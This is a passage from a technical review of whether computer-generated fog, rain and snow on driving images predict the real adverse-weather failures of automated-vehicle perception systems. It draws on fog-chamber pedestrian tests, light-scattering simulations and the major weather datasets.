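# Whether synthetic fog, rain and snow predict real adverse-weather perception failures

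## What it takes to predict a real weather failure

Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems detect other road users with cameras, radar and lidar, a scanner that measures distance by timing laser pulses. Perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects and their positions, or labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or person. Most of this software learns from labelled examples, most of which show dry roads in good light. Fog reduces contrast and weakens laser pulses, raindrops and snowflakes reflect the pulses back too early, and water on the glass blurs the camera's view. A detector that finds almost every pedestrian on a clear day may therefore miss many of them in fog, and developers want to know how many before anyone relies on it.

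Finding perception failures by driving in real weather is slow because thick fog is rare. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, put it at 0.01% of typical driving in North America, and even foggy regions get visibility below 50 m no more than about 15 times a year. General driving datasets also contain little fog. Foggy images make up 0.18% of BDD100K, a large American collection of driving video, according to *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin* (2023). Labels are expensive too, since a person has to trace objects that the weather partly hides. Some of the most important tests, such as a pedestrian stepping out in dense fog, are too dangerous to stage on a public road.

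Developers simulate bad weather by taking a clear image or lidar scan that people have already labelled, adding fog, rain or snow by formula, and running the detector again. The old labels still apply, and the same street can be tested at ten fog densities. But the synthetic weather may differ from real weather in ways that affect the detector. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests and describes two ways a verdict can be wrong. A simulation milder than reality hides failures and creates false confidence, while a harsher one raises false alarms, so engineers spend time on defects of the simulator. For weather, the first error is *under-prediction*, where synthetic weather reduces the detector's performance less than real weather does. The second is *over-prediction*,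 where it reduces performance more.

Papers use the terms for different kinds of weather data loosely. *Synthetic weather* is fog, rain or snow that a computer adds to clear recordings or generates in a simulator. *Artificial weather* consists of physical droplets that machines spray in a chamber or along a test track. *Real weather* is natural and recorded on the road. DENSE, the European project behind one of the main bad-weather datasets, calls some of its chamber recordings "real" weather. That label fits the droplets better than the scene, which was staged in a 30 m chamber run by the French institute Cerema and contains no distant objects.

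### The fog formula

Most synthetic fog on camera images comes from one equation, the Koschmieder model, which is about a century old. For each pixel,

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the pixel's value in the clear image, and I is its value in fog. The transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera from distance d. The extinction coefficient β is the rate per metre at which the air removes light from a beam. A is the airlight, daylight that the fog scatters into the lens. The first term fades the object, and the second adds a whitish haze that thickens with distance.

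Fog adds the same veil to two surfaces at the same distance, so subtracting one pixel from the other cancels A: I₁ − I₂ = (J₁ − J₂)·t. The difference in brightness between a pedestrian and the wall just behind therefore shrinks by the factor t, however bright the fog is.

Meteorologists usually give fog density as a distance, the meteorological optical range (MOR). The *meteorological optical range* entry in CIE's international lighting vocabulary defines it as the path length over which air removes 95% of a parallel beam. Setting t to 0.05 gives β = −ln(0.05)/MOR, or about 3.0/MOR. Before instruments measured visibility, human observers judged whether they could recognise distant objects against the sky, according to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*. MOR uses a fixed 5% threshold, so it depends only on the air and not on the observer's eyesight. The American Meteorological Society's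 *Meteorological range* entry makes the same point about the closely related range for a black target. By convention, fog begins when visibility falls below 1 km, so β in fog is at least 0.003 per metre.

Bijelic and colleagues show chamber recordings at a visibility of 23 m, where the extinction coefficient β is 3.0/23, or 0.13 per metre. An object 10 m away keeps exp(−1.30), or about 27%, of its contrast. At 20 m it keeps exp(−2.61), or about 7%, because doubling the distance squares the surviving fraction. If a dark coat and a pale wall differ by 150 grey levels in clear air, on a scale of 0 to 255, they differ by 41 levels at 10 m and 11 at 20 m. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, out and back, so the fog reduces the signal from an object at 10 m by the same fraction as it reduces camera contrast at 20 m.

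The equation doesn't give the contrast at which a detector fails, which can only be found by running the detector. The 5% threshold is a convention based on human eyesight, and a neural network might fail at 20% contrast or still work at 3%.

The equation also simplifies real fog. It needs a distance for every pixel, and its usual form applies a single β and a single A to the whole image, although neither is that uniform outdoors. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed very quickly along their routes. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) measured airlight in more than 2,000 real daytime fog images and found averages of about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.85 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The values developers choose when they render fog onto street images affect the result. Rain and snow are harder to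 model because drops and flakes are large enough to appear individually, and no formula this short covers them. Their severity is usually given as a rate, in millimetres of water per hour.

### Four things a test could predict

"Does synthetic fog predict real failures?" is really several questions, because a test could get different things right.

A synthetic test could predict a model's score in real bad weather, which a developer needs to check a requirement such as finding 95% of pedestrians at a given distance. It could predict the *loss from clear*, which is a model's clear-weather score minus its bad-weather score. It could predict how several models rank, which is enough for choosing among them. Or it could predict which objects the detector misses, which anyone trying to repair the detector needs more than an average score.

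Results in synthetic fog can easily differ from results in real fog, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose we test three models in clear weather, in real fog and in synthetic fog of supposedly the same density.

| Model | Clear | Real fog | Synthetic fog | Real loss | Synthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 60 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| C | 70 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 |

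Synthetic fog puts the models in the right order with the right spacing, so the Pearson correlation between the two fog columns is a perfect 1. This statistic measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) to 1 (they rise together). Adding 20 to every number in a column, or halving them all, does not change it. Yet every synthetic score here is 20 points too low, and model A's loss is three times as large in synthetic fog as in real fog. The test therefore looks flawless if judged only by the correlation and useless if judged only by model A's row.

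Synthetic scores can also match the real average but rank the models wrongly. Suppose the synthetic scores had been 50, 60 and 70. Their average is 60, the same as in real fog, but their correlation with the real scores is −1. A developer relying on them would pick model C, the worst of the three in real fog. Synthetic fog can also predict how many points a model loses without predicting its score. For example, a model might fall from 80 to 70 under synthetic fog on easy streets, and from 60 to 50 in real fog on hard ones. It loses 10 points both times, but its score in synthetic fog is 20 points higher than in real fog.

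Correlations are the most quotable results in this literature. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, report correlations of 0.87 for snow and 0.35 for fog across a set of segmentation models. They limit their favourable conclusion to relative analysis, which is easy to omit when citing the figures.

Missed objects are the hardest of the four to check, because an average score doesn't show which objects were missed. A detector could miss 30 of 100 pedestrians in real fog and 30 of the same 100 in synthetic fog, and they could be entirely different pedestrians. Real fog and real snow show a similar mismatch. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021) trained DeepLabv3+, a 2018 segmentation network, separately on fog and on snow and tested each version in its own weather. The overall scores were close, at 68.7 in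 fog and 70.5 in snow, but the scores for the class "person" were 53.5 and 78.2. Sidewalks scored higher in fog (77.4) than in snow (70.9), where snow cover made them look like road. A synthetic fog that produced snow's pattern of errors could therefore come close to real fog's overall score while predicting almost nothing about errors on pedestrians.

### How the scores work

A detector attaches a confidence to every object it reports. Lowering the confidence threshold helps it find more of the true objects (higher recall) but usually produces more false alarms (lower precision). *Average precision*, or AP, is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so it reflects both kinds of error. The mean AP over classes is called mAP. The *miss rate* is the share of true objects for which the detector reports nothing, at a stated threshold or a stated level of false alarms. It is the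 plainer measure for safety, because AP can fall when snowflakes cause false detections even if the detector still finds every pedestrian. A miss rate would distinguish that case from one in which the detector misses pedestrians.

The usual score for segmentation is *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). For each class, intersection over union is the number of pixels assigned to that class in both the prediction and the ground truth, divided by the number assigned to it in either. mIoU is the average over classes. Rare classes therefore count as much as common ones, but within a class large areas outweigh small ones, so a distant pedestrian of forty pixels barely affects the score.

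AP scores from different datasets may not be comparable, because AP depends on when a detection counts as a match. Many benchmarks require the predicted box to overlap the true one by some fraction. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the distance between the two centres on the ground, averaging AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, because a small position error can leave a thin object such as a bicycle with no overlap. Under the distance rule, a camera-based detector beat two lidar-based ones on bicycles, whereas under the overlap rule bicycles and pedestrians could not score above zero. Comparing the drop in AP within each dataset is therefore safer than comparing AP values across datasets.

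### Three sources of real bad weather

Most of the evidence on real weather comes from a few datasets, and their limits carry over into whatever conclusions rest on them.

| Dataset | Place | Labelled material | Weather | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Switzerland | 4,006 bad-condition images, with a class for every pixel | 1,000 fog, 1,000 rain, 1,000 snow, 1,006 night | Chosen by eye, no measurement |
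| DENSE, road | Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland | About 12,000 frames, with 2D and 3D boxes | About 5,500 clear, 1,000 light fog, 1,000 dense fog, 4,000 rain or snow | Annotators' estimate |
| DENSE, chamber | Cerema, France | 1,500 frames, with boxes | Fog, by day and night lighting | Set to an MOR of 30, 40 or 50 m |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 40,000 frames from 1,000 scenes of 20 s, with 3D boxes | 19.4% rain, 11.6% night | None |

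ACDC is the standard test for segmentation in bad weather. *ICM* (2026), a September paper on adapting models from clear to bad weather, still uses it as the target dataset. Each ACDC image took about 3.3 hours to label. Sakaridis and colleagues looked for intense weather but did not record fog density, rain rate or snowfall rate, so nobody knows what meteorological optical range (MOR) a synthetic copy of ACDC's fog should have.

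DENSE, also known as Seeing Through Fog after its main dataset, covers more sensors. Its test car carried a stereo camera, two lidars, a radar, a thermal camera and a gated camera, which fires a flash and opens its shutter after a set delay so that it records only light from a chosen range of distances. The car drove 10,000 km in February and December 2019. It had a weather station for temperature, wind and humidity, but people labeled the fog, calling it light when they judged visibility to be under 1 km and dense when under 100 m. These categories are so wide that an object 30 m away keeps 41% of its contrast at an MOR of 100 m and 5% at an MOR of 30 m, yet both count as dense fog. Only the frames recorded in a fog chamber have a known fog density. A depth-measurement benchmark from the same project varies visibility from 20 to 100 m in 5 m steps.

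Annotators of nuScenes applied the "rain" tag to any scene with drops on the windshield, whether or not rain was falling. Caesar and colleagues compared detectors' mAP on the rainy part of the validation set with their mAP on the whole set. For two 2019 detectors, mAP was 10% and 6% lower on the rainy part, in relative terms, and for a third it was 3% higher. This doesn't show that rain is harmless, because some of those roads may only have been wet and the whole set included the rainy scenes.

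### Weather is not the only thing that changes

Real foggy images differ from clear ones in lighting, location and traffic as well as fog. Fog comes in certain months and at certain hours, which changes the light, and it settles in certain places. Mohamed and Huang point out that foggy streets also hold fewer vehicles and pedestrians because people stay at home. The fog test set they assembled from DENSE has 1,140 images and 3,362 labelled objects, about three per image. An emptier street has fewer objects blocking one another from view, which makes detection easier, but it may also have a larger share of distant or unusual objects, which makes detection harder. The difference in scores between foggy and clear images therefore reflects traffic as well as weather. The same problem affects nuScenes, where scores drop by 36% to 58% at night, but night scenes also contain very few objects.

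HRNet, a segmentation network from around 2020, scored 80.4 mIoU on Cityscapes, a set of clear street images, when trained on Cityscapes. The same training gave 35.3 on ACDC's images of bad weather and night. ACDC was also shot with a different camera on Swiss streets, so we can't tell how much of the 45-point drop came from the weather and darkness. When Sakaridis and colleagues trained HRNet on both datasets together, it scored 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC. The ACDC images evidently still contained most of the information the network needed, but the network trained only on Cityscapes had never seen images like them.

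ACDC partly solves this problem with paired images, probably its most useful feature for judging synthetic weather. It uses GPS to match each bad-weather image with a clear one of the same place, taken on another drive along the same route. Subtracting a model's score on the bad-weather images from its score on the 1,503 labelled clear ones comes much closer to measuring the true loss from clear conditions, because the buildings, road layout and country stay the same. But the cars, pedestrians and light differ. The camera was also in front of the windshield on clear days and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so the bad-weather images include any effects of the glass. One could argue that drops on the glass are part of rainy weather, but it is harder to justify counting the glass's effects as part of fog.

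The paired clear images also solved a labelling problem. In real fog, an annotator cannot draw a box around a car that nobody can see. In synthetic fog, the labels come from the clear image, so the car is still labelled; Mohamed and Huang, for instance, kept the original boxes unchanged. At an MOR of 50 m, a car 80 m away keeps under 1% of its contrast, about two grey levels out of 255. Failing to detect that car counts as a miss in the synthetic test, but not in a real test whose annotators worked from the foggy image alone. Synthetic fog would then over-predict failure even if every pixel were perfect. ACDC's annotators consulted the clear image to label regions that the weather had obscured, and marked those regions in a separate mask, so a comparison can include or exclude them. Box datasets may rely on other sensors. For example, nuScenes requires at least one lidar or radar point on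 an object, and heavy weather can affect whether an object meets that requirement.

A comparison is *severity-matched* when both sides have the same measured fog density, rain rate or snowfall rate. Comparisons with ACDC or the DENSE road recordings cannot be severity-matched, so the synthetic density is a free choice. Agnihotri and colleagues used level 3 on a five-step scale because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. That is sensible, but it doesn't tie the fog to a particular visibility. It is usually possible to find a density at which the synthetic loss equals the real one, so such a match proves very little. The order of models and the pattern of missed objects are harder to match by adjusting density alone. To check predictions of the score and the loss, there is no good substitute for a measured meteorological optical range (MOR) and the same scene recorded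 with and without fog, which for now mostly means using a fog chamber.

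## Pedestrian detection in fog-chamber fog and in computed fog

In Cerema's PAVIN chamber, where the DENSE project recorded its fog, researchers can film a pedestrian in clear air and again in fog of a measured density. In October 2022, Charlotte Segonne and Pierre Duthon did this with 100 pedestrians. They also added computed fog of the same density to the clear recordings and ran one detector on both kinds of foggy image. Their paper, *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, therefore tests synthetic fog against chamber fog of the same density.

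### The experiment

The set was a small street with a crosswalk, a parked Renault Mégane, trees, traffic signs and a picnic table. Each pedestrian walked a fixed route of about a minute, twice in a row. On the route they faced the camera, turned away from it and crossed its view at up to about 18 m. Forty-two pedestrians carried nothing that changed their outline, 25 carried something small, such as a backpack or a plant, and 33 carried something large, such as a snowboard or an open umbrella. They repeated the walk in "medium" fog, set to an MOR of 23 m, and in "dense" fog, set to 10 m. Segonne and Duthon also filmed everyone in darkness, but their results cover only daylight.

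Segonne and Duthon computed the synthetic fog with the Koschmieder formula, using a stereo camera to get the distance of each pixel. One version kept the MOR at 23 m throughout. The other used the MOR that the chamber's instruments had recorded at the matching moment of the foggy walk, mostly between 19 and 26 m. For the airlight A, they averaged the brightest 10% of the pixels. They added the fog to real photographs and left the test of a fully virtual street for later, although the paper's title mentions a "digital twin". Using real photographs makes the comparison cleaner, because the camera, the people and the street are the same in the real and synthetic fog.

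The detector was YOLOv3, a widely used network from 2018, and it was scored with a form of average precision. A detection counts as correct if the intersection over union of the predicted and labelled boxes is at least 70%. The precision-recall curve starts at a confidence of 0.3, so a pedestrian detected with lower confidence counts as missed.

### The loss is more than half too large

The last two columns below are simple subtractions from the published scores, with a range for the two versions of synthetic fog.

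| Pedestrians | Clear | Chamber fog | Synthetic, recorded MOR | Synthetic, fixed 23 m | Chamber loss | Synthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (100) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.14–0.15 |
| No accessory (42) | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.14–0.15 |
| Small accessory (25) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Large accessory (33) | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13–0.14 |

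Segonne and Duthon describe the gap between the two fogs as about 10% of the chamber score, and 0.50 is 10.7% below 0.56. (Their abstract puts the disparity at under 10%, but it reaches 13.1% for people with small accessories.) The 10% figure is a fair description of the scores in fog, but a developer who wants to know how much harm fog does needs the drop from the clear-weather score, which synthetic fog predicts much less accurately. YOLOv3's score dropped by 0.09 in chamber fog, from 0.65 to 0.56, and by 0.14 or 0.15 in synthetic fog, which is 56% to 67% more. Because the scores have only two decimals, the true excess could be anywhere between about 40% and 90%.

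Testing a detector on fog that is too thick over-predicts its failures, so the more likely harm is that a manufacturer rejects a good detector. Segonne and Duthon write that such testing leaves pedestrians "more endangered", which seems backwards, because a detector that passes the harder test should also pass the easier one.

### How firm the difference is

A gap of 0.05 or 0.06 is small compared with how much the score can vary depending on which pedestrians are tested. Segonne and Duthon repeatedly drew random groups of pedestrians and recalculated the score. With two people per group, the scores in medium chamber fog had a standard deviation of 0.16, or 30% of the average. Groups needed 15 people to bring the standard deviation below 10% of the average, to 0.05. Segonne and Duthon point out that current standard tests of emergency braking use a single certified dummy. If they had filmed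 15 people in chamber fog and added computed fog to images of 15 others, chance alone could have hidden the gap or doubled it. They used the same 100 people for both kinds of fog, which removes most of that variation, and the gap has the same sign in all three accessory groups, which have no pedestrians in common. The gap is therefore probably real, although the paper gives no confidence interval for it.

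The chamber's fog also varied. When Segonne and Duthon sorted the medium-fog frames by recorded MOR, the score was 0.50 at 19–21 m, 0.54 at 22 m, 0.59 at 23 m and 0.64 at 24–26 m. Synthetic fog at 23 m scored 0.51, so it lowered the score about as much as chamber fog with an MOR 2 to 4 m shorter. The over-prediction looks larger when both fogs are compared at exactly 23 m, where the loss was 0.06 in the chamber and 0.14 in synthetic fog.

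That last comparison may be unreliable, though. In the sorted scores, fog with an MOR of 25 m does almost no harm, since 0.64 is nearly the clear score, while fog of 20 m lowers the score by 0.15. The synthetic-fog score was much less sensitive to density. It fell by only 0.01 when the recorded values, which averaged 21.8 m, replaced a fixed 23 m, whereas the chamber score fell by 0.05 between 23 and 22 m. The formula may understate how quickly detection worsens with density. Or the frames at 24–26 m may have shown people who were easier to detect, because sorting by MOR alone does not balance the groups for who was walking and where. The version that follows the recorded MOR avoids this problem, so its loss of 0.15 against 0.09 is the best single estimate.

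Accessories had a larger effect than medium fog. In clear air, the score fell from 0.74 for people without an accessory to 0.48 for people with a large one. Part of this drop may come from the labels, since the annotators drew each box around the person and the accessory together. A detector that boxes only the body of someone holding a snowboard can fall short of the required 70% overlap. When Segonne and Duthon lowered the required overlap to 50%, the score for large accessories in clear air rose to 0.83.

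The loss in fog also depends on the overlap rule. At 50% overlap, medium chamber fog lowered the score for all pedestrians from 0.90 to 0.85, a loss of 0.05, compared with 0.09 at 70%. Much of the loss at 70% may therefore come from pedestrians that YOLOv3 detected but boxed inaccurately. Segonne and Duthon scored the synthetic fog only at 70%, so the extra loss there could come from missed pedestrians, less accurate boxes or both. Missed pedestrians matter more for emergency braking than inaccurate boxes.

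In dense fog the score fell to 0.08. People disappeared from the visible image once they had passed the crosswalk, about halfway down the scene, and the annotators had to find them with a thermal camera. Segonne and Duthon concluded that an MOR of 10 m was too dense for this kind of test and left it out of the comparison with synthetic fog. The formula explains the drop. At an MOR of 10 m, a person 18 m away keeps 0.5% of the original contrast, against 10% at an MOR of 23 m. In medium fog, detection was clearly worse on the crossing at 18 m, while in clear air distance made no difference. YOLOv3 therefore seems to have difficulty at around a tenth of the original contrast, though this is a rough indication from one detector in one room.

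Segonne and Duthon call their choice of YOLOv3 arbitrary and suggest repeating the test with other detectors. A newer detector might lose less performance in both kinds of fog, and the ratio between the losses might change. Researchers still use the kind of computed fog they tested. *FogDrive* (2026), a simulated driving dataset, applies the Koschmieder formula to every pixel for visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) adds synthetic fog with visibilities of 30, 50 and 75 m to a clear driving dataset, on the grounds that real datasets typically lack visibility labels.

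### Too much airlight

Before calculating any scores, Segonne and Duthon saw that the synthetic fog looked thicker than the chamber fog and that objects at the back of the scene were harder to make out. They suspect the cause is the airlight value, which is the average of the brightest 10% of pixels. In a greenhouse on a sunny day, those pixels may well show a translucent wall or a white target in direct light, both of which can be brighter than the fog.

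A wrong value for the airlight, A, doesn't change the difference between two neighbouring pixels, but it does change their relative contrast. Suppose a coat has a value of 50 and the wall behind it 200, both 18 m away at an MOR of 23 m. In fog they differ by 14 grey levels whatever A is. With A at 150, the coat comes out at 140 and the wall at 155, so the difference is 9% of the wall's brightness. With A at 230, they come out at 213 and 227, and the difference is only 6%. If the detector responds to relative contrast, detection is harder in the brighter fog. Segonne and Duthon recommend a better estimate of the airlight but did not rerun YOLOv3 with one, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

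Estimating the airlight is still an active problem. Mohamed and Huang look for it in pixels more than 1,000 m away, which are mostly sky, and limit its brightness using their measurements of real fog. Viewers comparing 440 image pairs preferred the results to those of an established method 93% of the time. This shows that the fog looks better, though that may not make it a better test. The method would also need adapting for a room where nothing is more than 30 m away.

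### Why one airlight value is never quite right

Even a perfect estimate would leave the formula with a single A for the whole image. The supplement to *SynFog*, a 2024 synthetic fog dataset, derives the airlight term in a way that makes the weakness easy to see. Take the narrow cone of air between one pixel of the camera and the object it views. A thin slice of fog at distance x, with thickness dx, scatters some of the surrounding daylight towards the lens. The amount is k·β·dx, where k describes how strongly daylight illuminates the slice. A more distant slice sends less light to the lens by a factor of x², but the cone is also wider there by x², so the two effects cancel. On the way to the lens, fog removes all but exp(−βx) of the slice's light. Adding up the slices from the lens to an object at distance d gives

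∫₀ᵈ k·β·exp(−βx) dx = k(1 − exp(−βd)).

This is the airlight term of the Koschmieder formula, with k in place of A. The last step works only if k is the same for every slice, because otherwise k has to stay inside the integral. Treating k as constant is a good approximation on an open road under an even grey sky, but it fails under a bridge, between tall buildings and beside a lamp, where some fog gets much more light than the rest.

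The other half of the formula is also flawed, because it treats every ray from the object that meets a droplet as lost to the image. At an MOR of 23 m, light travels 7.7 m on average between droplets. Over 18 m, about 10% of the light meets no droplets, 22% meets exactly one, and 68% meets two or more. But fog droplets scatter most light forwards, with a typical deflection of around 30 degrees. A ray that leaves a pedestrian slightly off course may therefore meet a second or third droplet that redirects it towards the lens. It then arrives from a slightly different direction and lands on a neighbouring pixel.

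Because of this effect, called multiple scattering, some light that the formula treats as lost still reaches the camera, so broad shapes may keep more contrast than exp(−βd) predicts. That light arrives out of place, which also blurs edges. The formula lowers the contrast of a pedestrian's outline but does not model this blur.

### Tracing the light instead

Another Cerema team, which also included Duthon, compared the formula with a simulator that follows the scattered light. In *SWEET* (2023) they begin with the radiative transfer equation, which tracks the brightness L of a ray as it crosses the fog. For a steady scene it amounts to

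dL/dx = −βL + (light scattered into the ray from all other directions).

Replacing the last term with a constant q gives the Koschmieder formula, with A = q/β. The simulator keeps the full term and estimates it by averaging many random trials (the Monte Carlo method). Each trial traces a path that starts at the camera and runs for a random distance. If the path meets a droplet, it turns in a random direction, with probabilities that depend on droplet size and wavelength. If it meets an object, the surface determines how it continues. The path ends at a light source or an absorbing surface. A clean image takes millions of such paths. Developers still use the Koschmieder formula largely because it needs only a few operations per pixel.

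The team rendered a city street and a country road with a viaduct, by day and by night, and applied the Koschmieder formula to the fog-free renderings for comparison. The fog on the city street had an MOR of 20 m, close to that of the pedestrian test. The daytime Koschmieder images were much too bright, and the contrast between objects and their surroundings fell almost to zero. Contrast fell less in *SWEET*'s images and in those of Mitsuba, an independent renderer. This agrees with the over-prediction in Segonne and Duthon's scores.

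The airlight again caused part of the difference. Both methods used the same value, which the team took from the sun's radiance. In the simulator, buildings shade the fog in the street, but the formula adds the airlight at full strength everywhere, so it made the shadow under the viaduct far too bright. A lower value would have reduced the difference, but no single value could be right for both that shadow and the open road.

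The error went in both directions. On the country road, the Koschmieder formula hid a car, some trees and the viaduct, which were all visible in the simulator's image. On the city street, two pedestrians on the right were partly visible in the Koschmieder image but invisible in the simulator's. Synthetic fog may therefore over-predict failures for one object and under-predict them for another in the same scene.

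There is little evidence on how realistic the simulator's own fog is. The team compared it with greyscale photographs of a different place, the A75 motorway in France, taken in fog with an MOR of 156 m, nearly eight times the MOR in the simulation. The photographs do support the point about edges, since the brightness across a painted road marking rises gradually in the foggy photograph, as it does across a kerb in the simulation, while the formula produces an abrupt step. The simulated surfaces had no texture, and the team did not run a detector, so the study does not show how much any of this matters for detection.

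### A fog box and a colour chart

In *SynFog*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared simulated fog with real fog in the same scene. They built a glass box 1.5 m long, 0.5 m wide and 0.5 m high, lined it with black cloth, and mounted light bars beside the front. They placed a standard chart of 24 colour patches inside and filled the box with mist from an ultrasonic atomiser until the chart was no longer visible. As the mist cleared, they photographed the chart with a phone every second and measured the mist's density with a laser. The extinction coefficient is ln(P₀/P)/u, where P₀ is the laser's power in clear air and P is its power after a distance u in fog.

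They then built a virtual copy of the box and matched its lamps, cloth, chart and camera to the real ones in clear air. For each measured fog density, they simulated the photograph twice, once with the standard scattering model (another name for the Koschmieder formula) and once with a complete simulation of the light paths, lens, sensor and image processing. Only the complete simulation reproduced the trends in the patches' red, green and blue values seen in the real photographs as the fog thickened.

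This is a fair test of the physics but a hard one for the formula, because black walls and a few lamps resemble a night scene, where nobody expects a single airlight value to work. The fog was also extremely dense, since hiding an object within 1.5 m requires an MOR of about 1.5 m. Xie and colleagues report matching trends but don't quantify the remaining error, and the test included no pedestrians or detector.

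Their point about sensor noise may be more relevant to a sunny greenhouse. They found that denser fog leaves more noise in real photographs once software has stretched the contrast. A camera in fog records a bright veil, and the random arrival of that light adds noise. Synthetic fog is too easy in this respect, because computing fog onto a clear photograph shrinks the photograph's noise by the same factor as its contrast. In the earlier example, a coat and a wall end up 14 grey levels apart. If the camera's noise is 3 levels, it stays at about 3 in real fog but falls to 0.3 in synthetic fog.

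The formula's excess airlight makes detection harder, as does its omission of light that scattering would have returned to the lens, while its sharp edges and missing noise probably make detection easier. In the pedestrian test, the net effect was to over-predict the loss, but the balance could shift with another airlight estimate, camera or scene. It would therefore be unwise to correct a synthetic loss by multiplying it by 0.6, the ratio suggested by the chamber figures.

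### Headlights and street lamps

At night, fog near a lamp receives far more light than fog a few metres away and scatters some of it towards the camera, so the lamp appears surrounded by a halo. A pedestrian beside the lamp or behind the halo may vanish, while one elsewhere at the same distance remains visible. The formula cannot produce this effect because it applies one airlight value to the whole image and fades the lamp like any other object. In *SWEET*'s night scenes, the simulator kept most of a street lamp's brightness and added a halo, whereas the formula almost erased the lamp and left the scene too dark.

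Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of headlights in the PAVIN chamber. They moved three panels, which reflected 5%, 50% and 90% of the light, away from a test car with its high beams on, and recorded how bright each panel appeared to an ordinary camera. In one series, a second car faced the camera with its high beams on. Although the MOR was a comparatively mild 50–60 m, nobody could make out objects in front of or near that car. The contrast between the panels vanished quickly once they were more than 15 m from the camera, a distance at which the formula for contrast loss in fog says an object should keep over 40% of its contrast. A synthetic test that omits the halos around headlights would therefore under-predict failures near oncoming cars, perhaps badly.

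Without the second car, the simple physics held up better. As the fog thickened, the 90% panel looked darker, the 5% panel brighter and the 50% panel about the same, just as a fading object and a growing veil should behave. Bijelic and colleagues fitted the brightness I of a panel at distance d with

I = I₀·exp(−β(d − d₀)) + I∞(1 − exp(−βₐ(d − d₀))).

I₀ is the panel's brightness without fog and I∞ is the airlight. The offset d₀ accounts for the headlights lighting a panel fully only from a certain distance. The airlight also needed its own attenuation rate, βₐ, because the panels were mostly not fully inside the beam. The curve matched the measurements well where the headlights reached. A good match is not very surprising with four adjustable values, but β, the rate at which the panel itself faded, was fixed by the measured MOR. The exponential fading in the Koschmieder formula therefore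 seems to hold at these distances, and the airlight is again the part that had to be modified.

### How far the chamber stands for natural fog

So far, chamber fog has been the standard for judging synthetic fog. The chamber makes its fog by spraying water through nozzles at 30 to 100 times atmospheric pressure. *Fog Classification by Their Droplet Size Distributions* (Duthon, Colomb and Bernardin, 2020) describes two kinds. Tap water produces droplets mostly 0.5 to 1 μm across, while demineralised water also produces a second group of 7 to 10 μm. The paper compares 4,970 measurements of chamber fog with published data and with natural fog near Paris, recorded by the same type of instrument. It concludes that both kinds fall within the range of natural radiation fog, which forms when the ground cools overnight. It also finds that the chamber's droplets were on the small side and very numerous,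 and that the chamber lacked fog with droplets above 10 μm.

In a review that the journal published alongside the paper, Marie Mazoyer of Météo-France, the French weather service, objected that the instrument could not detect the largest droplets, which block the most light in natural fog. Mazoyer also found the water content implausibly high for fog at ground level, where more than 0.4 grams per cubic metre would be unusual. In the final version, Duthon and colleagues limited their conclusions to radiation fog. They calculated that droplets up to 17 μm, the largest the instrument could detect, account for practically all the extinction in standard models of radiation fog, but for less than 10% in a model of advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface.

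Other sources describe natural fog differently. *Millimeter Wave High Resolution Radar Accuracy in Fog Conditions* gives typical droplet sizes of 5 to 50 μm. The water content it gives for a visibility of about 50 m, 0.5 grams per cubic metre, is above Mazoyer's limit. Droplet size also changes during a natural fog. *Fog–Haze Transition and Drivers in the Coastal Region* recorded small droplets merging into larger ones, which then fell out of the air, during fogs in the Yangtze delta.

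Droplet size may not matter much for an ordinary camera. Bijelic and colleagues repeated their panel measurements in both kinds of chamber fog, with mean droplet diameters of 2 and 6 μm, and the loss of contrast was the same within the error bars. They call the coarser kind advection fog, but Duthon and colleagues classify both as radiation fog, so the result is weak evidence about sea fog with droplets of 20 μm. Larger droplets scatter light more narrowly forwards, which should change the blur and the halos even at the same MOR.

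The extreme density is a more awkward problem, because Duthon and colleagues found no published droplet data for natural fog with an MOR between 10 and 100 m, the range that includes both of Segonne and Duthon's fogs. The team's paper relates the extinction coefficient to the water content W and the effective droplet diameter D by β = 3W/(ρD), where ρ is the density of water. At an MOR of 23 m, β is 0.13 per metre. If ground fog holds no more than 0.4 grams of water per cubic metre, as Mazoyer's limit implies, the effective diameter of its droplets can be at most about 9 μm. Natural fog this thick would then need fairly small droplets too, so the chamber fog seems less unusual than its critics suggest.

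The chamber needs such thick fog because it is short. Drivers more often meet fog with an MOR of 100 m or more, which hardly affects a pedestrian 18 m away and would reduce contrast to the chamber's 10% only at about 78 m. At that distance, a pedestrian is more than four times smaller in the image, and small pedestrians are hard to detect even in good weather. Small size and low contrast might together cause many more misses than either does alone, and a 30 m room is too short to test whether synthetic fog reproduces that combined effect. Bijelic and colleagues suggest using their fitted curve to extend the chamber results to greater distances. The curve could predict how bright a distant panel would look, but only a test on a real road could show whether a detector would find a person there.

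## Fog rendered onto clear street images and performance on real foggy roads

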